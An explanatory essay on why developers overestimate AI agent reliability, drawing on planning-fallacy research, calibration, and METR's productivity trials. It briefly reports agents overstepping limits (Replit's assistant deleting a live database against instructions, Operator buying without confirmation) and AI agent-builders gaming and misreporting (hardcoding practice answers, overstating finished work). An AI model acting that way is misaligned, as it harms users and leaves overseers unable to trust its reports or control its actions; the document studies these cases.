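# Correcting developer optimism about how reliable AI agents will be in deployment

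## What is being predicted, and what counts as optimism?

An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a code editor. Before an agent is released, its developers form some expectation, written down or not, of how often it will fail in real use. Developers are optimistic if, on average over many agents, they expect fewer failures than occur. The records of similar systems can be used to check for this optimism and correct it.

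### Agents, tests and launches

The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a system that runs a model in a loop to observe its surroundings, plan, call a tool, update its memory and check the outcome. An agent's mistakes can do damage directly because it changes records, moves money or deletes files as it works, often with little supervision, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no damage until somebody acts on it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of released systems, includes only those that can do most of their tasks independently, though they may still need a person's input for critical decisions.

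Developers test agents before release. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. Because results vary between runs, testers run several trials of the same task. Developers run the guide's automated tests during development, without real users.

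After launch, requests come from customers, who leave out order numbers, change their minds halfway and describe their problems in words no tester thought of. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that live tools also change, as companies migrate databases and alter the formats programs use to exchange data. A developer can reset a test database and run the trial again, but once a deployed agent sends a refund to the wrong account, the money has left the company. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use, and systematic evaluations of agents' reliability are few and lack common standards.

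How much a failure matters depends partly on whether a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect. A programmer who checks an agent's code before accepting it can reject a bad suggestion with only some annoyance, but an unattended customer-service agent's decisions take effect without review. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable on its own.

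They also describe cases in which agents that had looked capable in internal assessments failed after release. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser on a person's behalf, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. These incidents show that an agent can test well and still fail seriously. They cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because nobody has compared them with the number of tasks the same agents completed, and they do not show what the developers had expected.

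### What counts as a failure

Reliability engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time under stated operating conditions. This definition requires specifying what counts as a failure, what demands the system will meet (its operational profile) and the limits on its conditions of use. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of these is settled for agents in general. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, its users can ask for almost anything, and the software around it keeps changing. These things are easier to specify for an agent with a narrow job, but a forecast of "94% success" still means little until the team says which requests it covers and who decides whether the agent handled them properly.

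An agent's closing message is a poor guide to whether it completed the task. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying the flight is booked, but what counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. In Anthropic's sample test for a refund request, graders check that the refund went through, the ticket is closed, and the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the amount within a limit and sent a confirmation. An agent that skips the identity check fails this test even if the customer is honest and satisfied.

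A single failure rate mixes errors of very different severity. The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues imagines two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes misnames a folder, which takes seconds to fix, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Similarly, a badly formatted refund confirmation is a nuisance, but a wrong refund loses money for the company or the customer, and a team that counts the two together cannot tell how much money is at risk. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind of rule violation across all the models the study tested on τ-bench, a public test in which agents deal with simulated customers. The study measures consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, but leaves safety out of the overall average so that good routine behaviour cannot mask rare disasters. A developer's forecast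 needs the same separation, with one rate for all failures and another for serious ones.

### Three numbers

The discussion from here on uses an invented example, in which a retailer's team builds an agent to handle refund requests and tests it on 200 cases. The agent passes 188 of them, or 94%. It passes 176 of the 180 routine cases (97.8%) and 12 of the 20 hard ones (60%), so the hard cases make up a tenth of the test but two thirds of the failures. The team expects the agent to succeed on 94% of requests in real use.

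The 94% figure appears there twice, with different meanings. The test score measures how the agent did on 200 cases that the team chose. The developer forecast is the team's belief about how the agent will handle future requests. The field success rate, the share of real requests that the agent handles correctly after launch, is still unknown when the team makes its forecast. By using the test score as its forecast, the team assumes that real requests will resemble the test cases in difficulty and in everything else that affects the result.

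Suppose the field success rate turns out to be 85%, and two other teams had the same test result as this one but drew different conclusions from it.

| What the team did with its test score | Test score | Developer forecast | Field success rate | Test-to-field gap | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried it over unchanged | 94% | 94% | 85% | 9 points | +9 points |
| Lowered it to allow for real conditions | 94% | 85% | 85% | 9 points | 0 |
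| Lowered it too far | 94% | 80% | 85% | 9 points | −5 points |

The test-to-field gap is nine points in every row, but only the team that expected its test score to hold in the field was too optimistic. The gap is the sum of the allowance the team made (test score minus forecast) and the team's error (forecast minus field success rate). A study that compares only test scores with field results measures this sum. To tell whether developers were optimistic, a researcher also needs to know what they expected, preferably from a record they made before launch.

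Test scores can also be too low. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and when Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26, accuracy rose significantly across the models. A team may therefore have good reason to forecast a higher success rate in the field than its test score.

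### Bias and noise

Forecasts can be wrong through bias or noise. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that bias is the average of the errors and noise is their variability. His co-authors Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, describe ten analysts predicting a company's sales. The disagreement among the analysts is noise, and if their average forecast is two points above the actual figure, they have an optimistic bias.

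The mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. Suppose that over five launches a company's forecasts exceed the field success rate by 9, 5, 7, 3 and 6 percentage points. The bias is the average error, 6 points, and the noise is the standard deviation around it, 2 points, so the mean squared error is 36 + 4 = 40. A second company has errors of +8, −8, +6, −6 and 0. Its bias is zero, but its mean squared error is also 40, all from noise. Subtracting six points from every forecast would remove the first company's bias and reduce its mean squared error from 40 to 4, but it would introduce a bias into the second company's forecasts and raise their mean squared error to 76.

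Suppose we know only that one agent did eight points worse than its developers forecast. An error of that size would look ordinary in either company's record. Chance can also produce a shortfall. If the refund agent's true success rate were exactly 94% and requests were independent, there would still be a probability of about 8% that six or more of the first 50 requests went wrong, for a success rate of 88% or less. Asking ten engineers to forecast the same launch doesn't help much, since one unforeseen fault could make all ten forecasts too high. Evidence of bias has to come from many launches, and the successful ones must be counted along with those that made the news.

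Kahneman also uses "bias" for the mental mechanism behind an error, and he says people can recognise bias of this kind in a single decision. For example, if the minutes of a meeting record that a team discarded bad test results because it disliked them, the minutes are evidence of wishful thinking, however the agent later performs. Poor performance alone would not be evidence of wishful thinking. Kahneman says that noise, unlike this kind of bias, cannot be identified in a single judgment.

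### Inside view, outside view and reference class

An inside view is a forecast that starts from the details of the case, such as the refund agent's design, its known bugs and its 188 passes. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* attributes overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view, which anchors predictions on plans and scenarios.

An outside view is a forecast that starts from the outcomes of similar past cases, such as how often other customer-service agents failed after launch. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this the external approach in *Intuitive Prediction*. They recommended asking how long similar projects usually take as well as what difficulties the current one faces.

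The reference class is the set of past cases to which the forecaster compares the new one. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman uses it to make a baseline prediction, which is the forecast you would make if you knew only the case's category. He then adjusts that prediction for the case's particulars.

Kahneman and Tversky also attributed the planning fallacy to neglect of such records. The fallacy is the tendency to predict that one's own project will go better than similar ones have gone. But an outside view can also raise a forecast, as it would for the refund team if comparable agents had usually done better in the field than in testing.

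### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that those given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Weather forecasters were among the first to check their calibration. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that when the forecast chance was 80% or more, it rained only about half the time.

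Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, also proposed a score for such forecasts. For events that either happen or do not, the score for one forecast is now usually calculated as (f − y)², where f is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Suppose the refund team gives a probability of 0.94 that the agent will handle the next request correctly. If it does, the score is (0.94 − 1)² = 0.0036; if it fails, the score is (0.94 − 0)² = 0.8836. Lower scores are better, and the Brier score of a series of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for both success and failure, which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.

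The Brier score rewards honest forecasts, because its expected value is lowest when the forecast f equals the true probability of success p. That expected value is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², and the forecaster controls only the second term. If the true rate is 85%, a forecast of 94% has an expected score of 0.1356, compared with 0.1275 for a forecast of 85%. This is a small penalty for a nine-point error, and it takes many requests to distinguish it from chance. A forecast of 76% would have the same penalty, because the error is squared. The Brier score therefore doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low, so a test for optimism also has to look at the average signed error.

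A forecast can be well calibrated without being informative. Suppose the refund agent performs in the field exactly as it did in the test, with the same mix of cases. A team that gives every request a 94% chance of success is then perfectly calibrated, with an expected Brier score of 0.0564. A team that gives routine requests 97.8% and hard ones 60% is also calibrated, but its expected score is better, at 0.0436, because it can tell which requests are more likely to fail.

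Much of the published work on calibration in agents examines how well agents judge their own success, rather than how well developers predict it. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after it had finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded, and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Developers make their forecast before launch and from different evidence, and it can be far too high even when the agent's own estimates are accurate.

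## Why do people overestimate their own plans?

Psychologists have studied optimism about one's own work mainly by asking people when they will finish something and comparing their answers with when they actually finish. The error they find most often is the planning fallacy. The refund team would commit it if it knew that comparable agents had done ten points worse after launch than in testing and still expected its own agent to stay at 94%.

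### Kahneman and Tversky's diagnosis

In a 1977 report published in 1979, Kahneman and Tversky blamed the planning fallacy on the inside view, in which people rely mainly on the details of the case at hand, even when those details are scanty and unreliable. A plan consists almost entirely of such details. It describes one way to complete the project, so a forecaster who imagines carrying it out thinks of few of the obstacles that delayed other projects.

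Many forecasters sense this and add a margin for slippage. Kahneman and Tversky thought the margin was rarely large enough, because the first estimate acts as an anchor and keeps the adjusted one too close to it. They also expected people who know a project in detail, or are deeply involved in it, to neglect past cases more, because the project looks unique to them. The wording of the question can matter too. People asked what a new product will cost tend to add up the costs of its components, but people asked by what percentage it will exceed its budget are more likely to think of earlier overruns. The refund team could ask how many points its agent's success rate will fall after launch, rather than how often the agent will succeed.

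Kahneman's best-known example comes from a team he worked with in Israel in 1976 on a school curriculum about judgement and decision-making. He asked the members to write down privately how long the draft would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled similar teams at the same stage. About 40% of them had given up, and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The expert rated the present team slightly below average, yet his own written estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. Kahneman says the expert had never connected what he knew about other teams with his forecast for this one. According to the version reprinted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, the members were experts in the logic of forecasting and nobody disputed that the figures were relevant. They dropped the subject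 and carried on, and the book took another eight years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the expert's figures "surely a fluke". We can't judge from one remembered episode how common the error is, but this team clearly had the record of similar projects and didn't use it.

The reprinted passage comes from *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. They argued that treating each problem as unique makes people's choices too cautious as well as their forecasts too optimistic. The choices are too cautious because people who consider each risk alone overlook how far gains and losses even out over many decisions. A team might therefore overestimate its agent and still refuse to release it for fear of one expensive mistake, so whether it launches is weak evidence of what it expected.

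### When every step looks likely

The inside view is optimistic partly because people overestimate the chance of outcomes that require several things to go right. A builder finishes on time only if there are no late deliveries, no strikes and no unusual weather. Each problem is unlikely, but Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that the chance of at least one may be substantial, and that people's intuitions don't account for this properly.

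*Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973; best known in the version *Science* published in 1974) explained the error as another case of anchoring. People start from the chance of a single step and adjust too little for the number of steps. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had tested this with bets on coloured marbles. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time, than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The seven draws succeed 48% of the time and the single draw 50%. But people preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which succeeds 52% of the time. They seem to have anchored on the 90% in the first case and the 10% in the second. Because the odds were so close, we can infer the direction of the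 error from these choices, but little about its size.

An agent's task is also a joint event. The refund agent has to read the request, find the order, check the customer's identity, apply the policy and issue the payment. An engineer who knows that each step rarely fails may still overestimate how often all of them succeed. Once the team has run 200 complete cases, it has less need to guess, because its 94% was measured on whole tasks. But the team can make the same error about conditions the test left out, such as a slow order database, a customer who changes their mind or a policy that changed overnight. It may dismiss each one as too unlikely to affect its forecast, even though the chance that at least one occurs may be high enough to matter.

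### What students predicted and what they did

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the diagnosis in five studies of students. In the first, they asked 37 psychology students close to finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. The students' best estimate averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. Only 30% finished by the date they had given. The researchers also asked when they would submit if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date. The averages leave out four students who still had not submitted two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer.

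The forecasts were still informative, since students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. Asking for the worst case cut the average underestimate from about 22 days to 7, but the typical size of an error, whether early or late, stayed almost unchanged at 23 days. Many of the best-guess forecasts had been within five or ten days of the actual date, while a minority were far too early. Extra pessimism made the forecasts in that minority more accurate but made some of the good ones worse.

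Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while estimating when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 74% of their thoughts were about the future, and nearly all of these were plans for getting the work done. Only 3% were about what might go wrong, and 7% were about past experience, mostly projects that had gone well. Yet as soon as the researchers asked, most of the students could describe a time they had finished late.

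In the fourth study, an experiment, the researchers gave 123 students the same computer tutorial, which took about an hour, and a deadline of one or two weeks. The computer recorded when each student finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled when they had usually finished similar assignments. A third group also recalled this, but before predicting, they worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern and wrote a plausible story, based on their experience, of how that could happen. In the fifth study, 123 other students each predicted when a particular member of the first group would finish.

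| Who made the prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error | Average size of error | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.3 days too early | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Students who recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 1.0 day too early | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Students who connected past and present | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.1 days too early | 1.9 days | 60% |
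| Observers of the unprompted students | 8.5 | 6.8 | 1.7 days too late | 2.7 days | 68% |

Recalling past experience by itself barely reduced the bias. Connecting it to the task removed the bias, but individual predictions were no more accurate, because students now predicted finishing too late about as often as too early. It's also uncertain whether past experience caused the change. Only one in eight students in the third group mentioned it when listing their thoughts, and the group's predictions did not follow the habits its members had reported. Buehler and colleagues accept that writing any story with a later ending might have had the same effect.

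The students' own record would also have misled them, by making their predictions far too pessimistic. They remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, but they finished the tutorial much earlier. Perhaps a short tutorial done for course credit was not much like the assignments they had in mind. This is a difficulty for any outside view, because it relies on past cases being similar to the current one.

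Observers erred in the opposite direction. Nearly half of them mentioned the other student's past, compared with 2% of the students making predictions for themselves. But observers who saw only the student's hopeful plans were also cautious, predicting 8.0 days on average, and most thought of things that might go wrong. Something besides the student's record must therefore have made them cautious. Not all later studies of outside forecasters have found the same pattern.

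### Rival explanations

Neglect of past cases accounts for the think-aloud results, but people may also consider a past failure and dismiss it. Students in the third study attributed their own late work to more temporary and more specific causes than they gave for a friend's. In the fourth, those who finished late described the cause as more temporary than those who finished on time did. An engineer who blames an earlier agent's failure on a database that the company has since replaced is reasoning the same way, and may be right. The students may also have been right, since Buehler and colleagues could not rule out that people who finish late lead less predictable lives. Showing a team the record of past cases ought to change its forecast if the team had neglected them, but a team that explains failures away will find a reason why each case doesn't apply.

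Wishful thinking is hard to separate from neglect of past experience, because wanting an outcome can change what people attend to. Kahneman and Tversky doubted that wishful thinking was the whole explanation, since people underestimate time and cost even when they are penalized for it. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier research in which a reward for finishing quickly made time predictions more optimistic by drawing attention to plans and away from experience. The paper's own data come from Manifold, where people bet play money on questions, including ones that users ask about their own lives. Across 6,150 of these personal questions, final prices implied that 49.4% of the outcomes would happen, and 45.0% did. Bettors did not overestimate the chance of outcomes that the person wouldn't want, such as a relapse or an illness. That pattern fits wishful thinking,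 though the prices came largely from other users, who had little obvious reason to care. A cleaner test would give two groups the same information about an agent and promise only one group a bonus if the agent succeeded.

Forecasters might also consult the past and misremember it. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed in 2005 that people underestimate how long future tasks will take because they underestimate how long past ones took. The students' memories don't clearly support this. In a class survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about two thirds of their projects later than expected, and in the tutorial experiment the performance they recalled was worse than their actual performance. But the students were recalling finishing dates, which depend on when a person starts, whereas Roy and colleagues were writing about how long the work takes. If faulty memory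 is to blame, people should forecast better from written records than from memory. A software team can test this more easily than a student can, because it has logs of what earlier agents did.

All of these explanations assume that people believe their forecasts. In 2003 Lovallo and Kahneman applied the planning fallacy to executives in *Delusions of Success*, an article for *Harvard Business Review*. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large public works, replied in a comment that they had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. Buehler and colleagues had allowed for the same possibility in government construction projects. In their second study they looked for a milder version, a wish to make a good impression. They told some students that the study would check the accuracy of their predictions and told others only that it concerned student activities. The two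 groups were equally optimistic. But Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone reported in 2006 that the bias disappeared when people made predictions anonymously, so the question remains open even for students, who weren't competing for funding.

To tell whether a team deliberately inflated its forecast, someone would have to compare the figure in the launch proposal with the same engineers' private estimates, ideally ones they were rewarded for getting right. Records of past failures may correct a team that is sincerely mistaken, but they won't change the forecast of a team that already expects 85% and writes 94% to get approval. In that case, whoever approves the launch would have to check the number or change what the team gains by inflating it.

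Selection can produce disappointment even without wishful thinking or deceit. Suppose a company builds five refund agents and launches the one with the best test score. Part of that score is probably luck, which won't carry over to deployment. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of firms that do exceptionally well one year and, on average, somewhat less well the next. They thought people mistakenly predict as if performance were equally likely to move towards the average or away from it. A forecaster who allowed for luck would expect the winning agent to do worse than its score. Selection cannot explain the tutorial experiment, because every student had the same task and nobody chose it for looking quick. A company could check for selection by also running some of the rejected agents on real requests. If selection is the whole cause, forecasts averaged over all five agents should be about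 right, even though the forecast for the winner is too high.

### From finishing dates to success rates

Most research on the planning fallacy concerns time and cost, and a developer's forecast of a success rate differs from these in several ways. Large errors in timing tend to be overruns, because a project can finish years late but only so early, whereas a forecast of a success rate can be far off in either direction unless the rate is close to 100%. A student's finishing date also depends on the student's own later effort, which good intentions make easy to overestimate, but a released agent's performance doesn't depend on how determined its developers are. Finally, the students each predicted a single event, while the refund team is predicting a rate over thousands of requests. Most of the luck will average out over that many requests, and the team could learn within weeks that its forecast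 was wrong.

In the planning experiments, Buehler and colleagues also asked students how certain they were of finishing by the date they had just given. In the second study, students were on average 74% certain of finishing their academic projects on time, and they finished 37% of them on time. For other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle, the figures were 70% and 42%. In the third study they were 84% and 44%. These forecasts were very poorly calibrated, but they are not independent evidence of optimism about success, because each student had chosen the date. Choosing too early a date is enough to make the stated certainty too high, and an agent's test has no close equivalent to that choice.

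*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) examines a problem closer to the developer's. It reports a 1985 survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently started or acquired a business. The owners estimated the odds that their own business would succeed and the odds for "any business like yours". On average, they put their own chances at 8.1 in 10 and those of similar businesses at 5.9. A third rated their own success as certain. About 68% thought their odds were better than those of similar businesses, and 5% thought they were worse.

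If these owners were typical of their trades, the odds they gave their own businesses and similar ones should have been about equal on average. Owners who had only just started were as confident as those who had been in business for 16 months or more, so the 2.2-point difference is hard to defend on the grounds that most of the firms had already lasted the better part of a year and outlived some weak competitors. Confidence also depended little on preparation. Nine characteristics that earlier research had linked to success, including education, experience and starting capital, together explained about 1% of the variation in the odds owners gave their own businesses. In contrast, the thesis students who predicted longer times did tend to take longer.

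Cooper and colleagues compared the owners' answers with earlier surveys, in which between 50% and 71% of firms had closed or changed hands after five years, rather than tracking what happened to the owners' own businesses. The comparison can't give the size of the error, because an owner who sells at a profit has not failed, and the questionnaire didn't define "succeeding" or set a time limit. The owners had already committed their money, and the researchers suspected that people exaggerate an option's merits once they have chosen it. Developers who forecast just before launch have usually spent months on the agent, so they could do the same.

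The Manifold questions had definite yes-or-no outcomes, as an agent's tasks do, and Chen and colleagues could check every one. The overestimate was 4.4 points, which is small compared with the students' overconfidence, but it was made by a crowd of bettors. People who posed questions about themselves left the opening price at the default 50% in 95% of cases, so the prices are little evidence of what they expected of themselves.

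None of these studies involved software agents. To show that developers commit the planning fallacy, a researcher would need developers' forecasts for their own agents and for comparable ones, both recorded before launch, and the field results. Cooper and colleagues collected both kinds of forecast but no outcomes, while Buehler and colleagues collected forecasts and outcomes for tasks that people carried out themselves. Developers also have a score from many trial runs, which the students and shop owners lacked, and these experiments don't show whether having such a score makes people more or less optimistic.

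## Do developers overestimate their agents?

In the closest thing to a direct test, a trial asked programmers to predict how much AI tools would speed up their work, and researchers then measured the effect. These programmers used the tools but hadn't built them. There is less evidence about the people who build such tools, and it comes mostly from interviews, advertising and a few launches that made the news.

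### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial recruited 16 programmers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, which took about two hours each. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task, which gave 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

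On average, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. After the study, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning made even more optimistic predictions than the programmers, although they had read a detailed description of the study and stood to earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate answer.

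| Forecast or result | Change in time with AI | Minutes for a task that takes 100 without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers, before the tasks | −24% | 76 |
| Programmers, after the study | −20% | 80 |
| 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

The planning fallacy alone can't explain why the programmers misjudged how much AI would help. A programmer who expects every task to take half as long as it does will be wrong about the hours but right about the percentage of time AI saves, because the predictions with and without AI are off by the same factor. The programmers also had a good idea of which tasks would take longest. Their predicted and actual times correlated at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without it.

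The programmers hardly changed their minds after many hours of using the tools, perhaps because none of them could see how long the same task would have taken without AI. Becker and colleagues suspect that the programmers' optimism also caused some of the delay. The programmers could leave the AI off, and presumably would have if they had noticed it was slowing them down. Instead they kept asking it for code and accepted less than 44% of what it produced.

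The measured slowdown applies to developers who knew large, old codebases very well and used the tools of early 2025. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) contrasts it with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which freelance programmers wrote a simple web server. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at only about 35%. Across the two trials, average estimates of the time saved ranged from 20% to 39%, while the actual effect ranged from a large saving to a loss. People may have relied on a general impression of AI rather than judging the specific task, which would lead them to overestimate its benefit on work that suits it badly and underestimate it on work that suits it well.

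### The 2026 follow-up

AI tools improved quickly after the trial. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with 57 programmers, 10 of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, suggest that AI had begun to save time. Among the returning programmers, AI cut task time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. Among the new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

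The true saving was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. The missing programmers and tasks are likely to be the ones that AI helps most, so METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit.

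The original group wrongly predicted a 24% saving for early 2025, but that figure lies well inside the interval for the returning programmers a year later. A forecast that was badly wrong for one generation of tools might therefore be about right for the next, and correcting a new forecast based on old errors could make it worse.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers about what they gained from AI. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have lowered their estimates because they knew how wrong the programmers in the 2025 trial had been. If so, a record of past errors changed their judgement. But METR notes that its staff may have corrected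 too far, or may do work that AI helps with less. The survey can't settle this because it didn't measure anyone's actual gain. METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had collected both self-reports and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

### What builders claim

Both METR experiments concern how useful AI is to its users, whereas a developer's forecast concerns how often an agent will fail. We can't work out one from the other, because an agent that gets every task right can still waste its user's time if it is slow or hard to instruct, while one that fails half its tasks can save time if the failures are easy to spot. The programmers in the trial also hadn't designed or tested the tools, and their reputations didn't depend on them. Evidence about agent developers has to come from what companies say about their own products.

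Lobentanzer's review gives several examples from medicine. Microsoft advertised an average saving of five minutes per patient encounter for DAX Copilot, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. A randomised trial with 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that DAX reduced the time spent on notes by 1.7%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Nabla, a rival product, reduced it by 9.5%. Another study of DAX found a saving of about 46 seconds per patient. These savings are far below the advertised five minutes, but the physicians in the randomised trial used the tools in only about a third of visits, and time spent on notes is only part of an encounter. Microsoft's advertisement is also weak evidence of what its engineers expected.

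The review's other medical cases compare test scores with later results. Epic, which supplies software to hospitals, had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for a model that predicts sepsis, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Outside researchers checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays and measured 0.63. This is a large drop from testing to real use, but Lobentanzer doesn't report what Epic's developers had expected. IBM publicised agreement as high as 96% between its Watson for Oncology system and a panel of cancer specialists. A later Korean study found 48.9% agreement, or 65.8% under a looser definition. IBM's figure was for lung cancer and the Korean one for colon cancer, so part of the difference may be due to the type of cancer rather than to real use.

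Lobentanzer concludes that expectations before deployment systematically exceed results. The medical evidence fits this for advertised benefits and published scores, but it is weaker evidence about what developers believe, and the Copilot trial suggests the opposite of Lobentanzer's conclusion.

Companies that sell agents to the public often advertise what the agents can do without giving a success rate, so their claims are hard to check. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, sorted the advertised uses of 102 products into three groups: operating other software, producing things such as slides, and researching or giving advice. They then watched 31 people who were new to agents try these kinds of tasks with Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Participants planned a holiday, made a slide deck or decided how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Most got reasonable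 results, but the researchers had deliberately chosen tasks they knew the agents could do.

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Each person did two tasks, so errors affected between 14 and 28 of the 62 sessions, or 23% to 45%. This range is not a failure rate, because an agent can recover from an error or produce a bad result without one. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many participants didn't realise anything had gone wrong. Some blamed their computer or their own ignorance. A company that counted only complaints would have missed many of these errors and might have continued to overestimate its agent's reliability.

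### What developers have to go on

Complaints and other user feedback matter because many teams have little else to judge their agents by. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected answers. Even if those teams had been chosen at random, the true share could be anywhere from about half to nine tenths. They were not a random sample, since the researchers started with companies in their own professional network.

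The 15 teams relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live system and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product. Most of this evidence arrives only after people start using the agent. A team without a test score can't repeat the refund team's mistake of expecting its 94% test score to hold in the field. But it presumably has to forecast from expert opinion, demonstrations or experience with earlier versions, and these encourage the inside view at least as much as a test score does. The other five teams had built their own benchmarks, four of them using existing material such as logs and support tickets.

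*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports similar difficulties from interviews with 19 people who build products on language models. The interviewees have to judge qualities that are hard to define, with limited resources and tight deadlines. In some businesses, feedback after launch is also slow. Pan and colleagues give the example of AI agents used in insurance, whose mistakes show up as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. A team that waits months to learn of such mistakes can keep an optimistic forecast in the meantime.

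Many teams nevertheless act as though they expect failures. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some of the teams interviewed had released their agents to their own employees first, where mistakes would do less harm, and others let an agent read data but not change it. These precautions don't show how often a team expects its agent to fail, because a team that expects 2% of tasks to fail and a team that expects 15% might both require human approval. Pan and colleagues' sample also leaves out projects that developers gave up on before the agents reached real users.

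AI systems can now build agents too, and *AgentSWE* (2026) compared these builders' reports with the agents they had made. In 11 runs, the builder finished with a score of at least 90 on the cases it could see, but the resulting agents averaged 9.9 on cases it had not seen. One builder had written the answers to its two practice cases into the program. In six of 42 final reports on newly created agents, the builder claimed to have completed work that its own records contradicted. All six overstated what the builder had done, and no report that admitted partial failure was contradicted in this way. However, these were reports on finished work, not forecasts, and human builders may not make the same mistakes.

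### Launches that made the news

A few companies have announced what they expected from an agent and later had to revise their plans in public. The best-known is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024, it said that its customer-service chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time staff (Hogg, 2024). OpenAI, which supplied the technology, reported that in its first month the assistant handled two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. OpenAI also reported that the assistant would improve Klarna's profit by an estimated $40 million in 2024.

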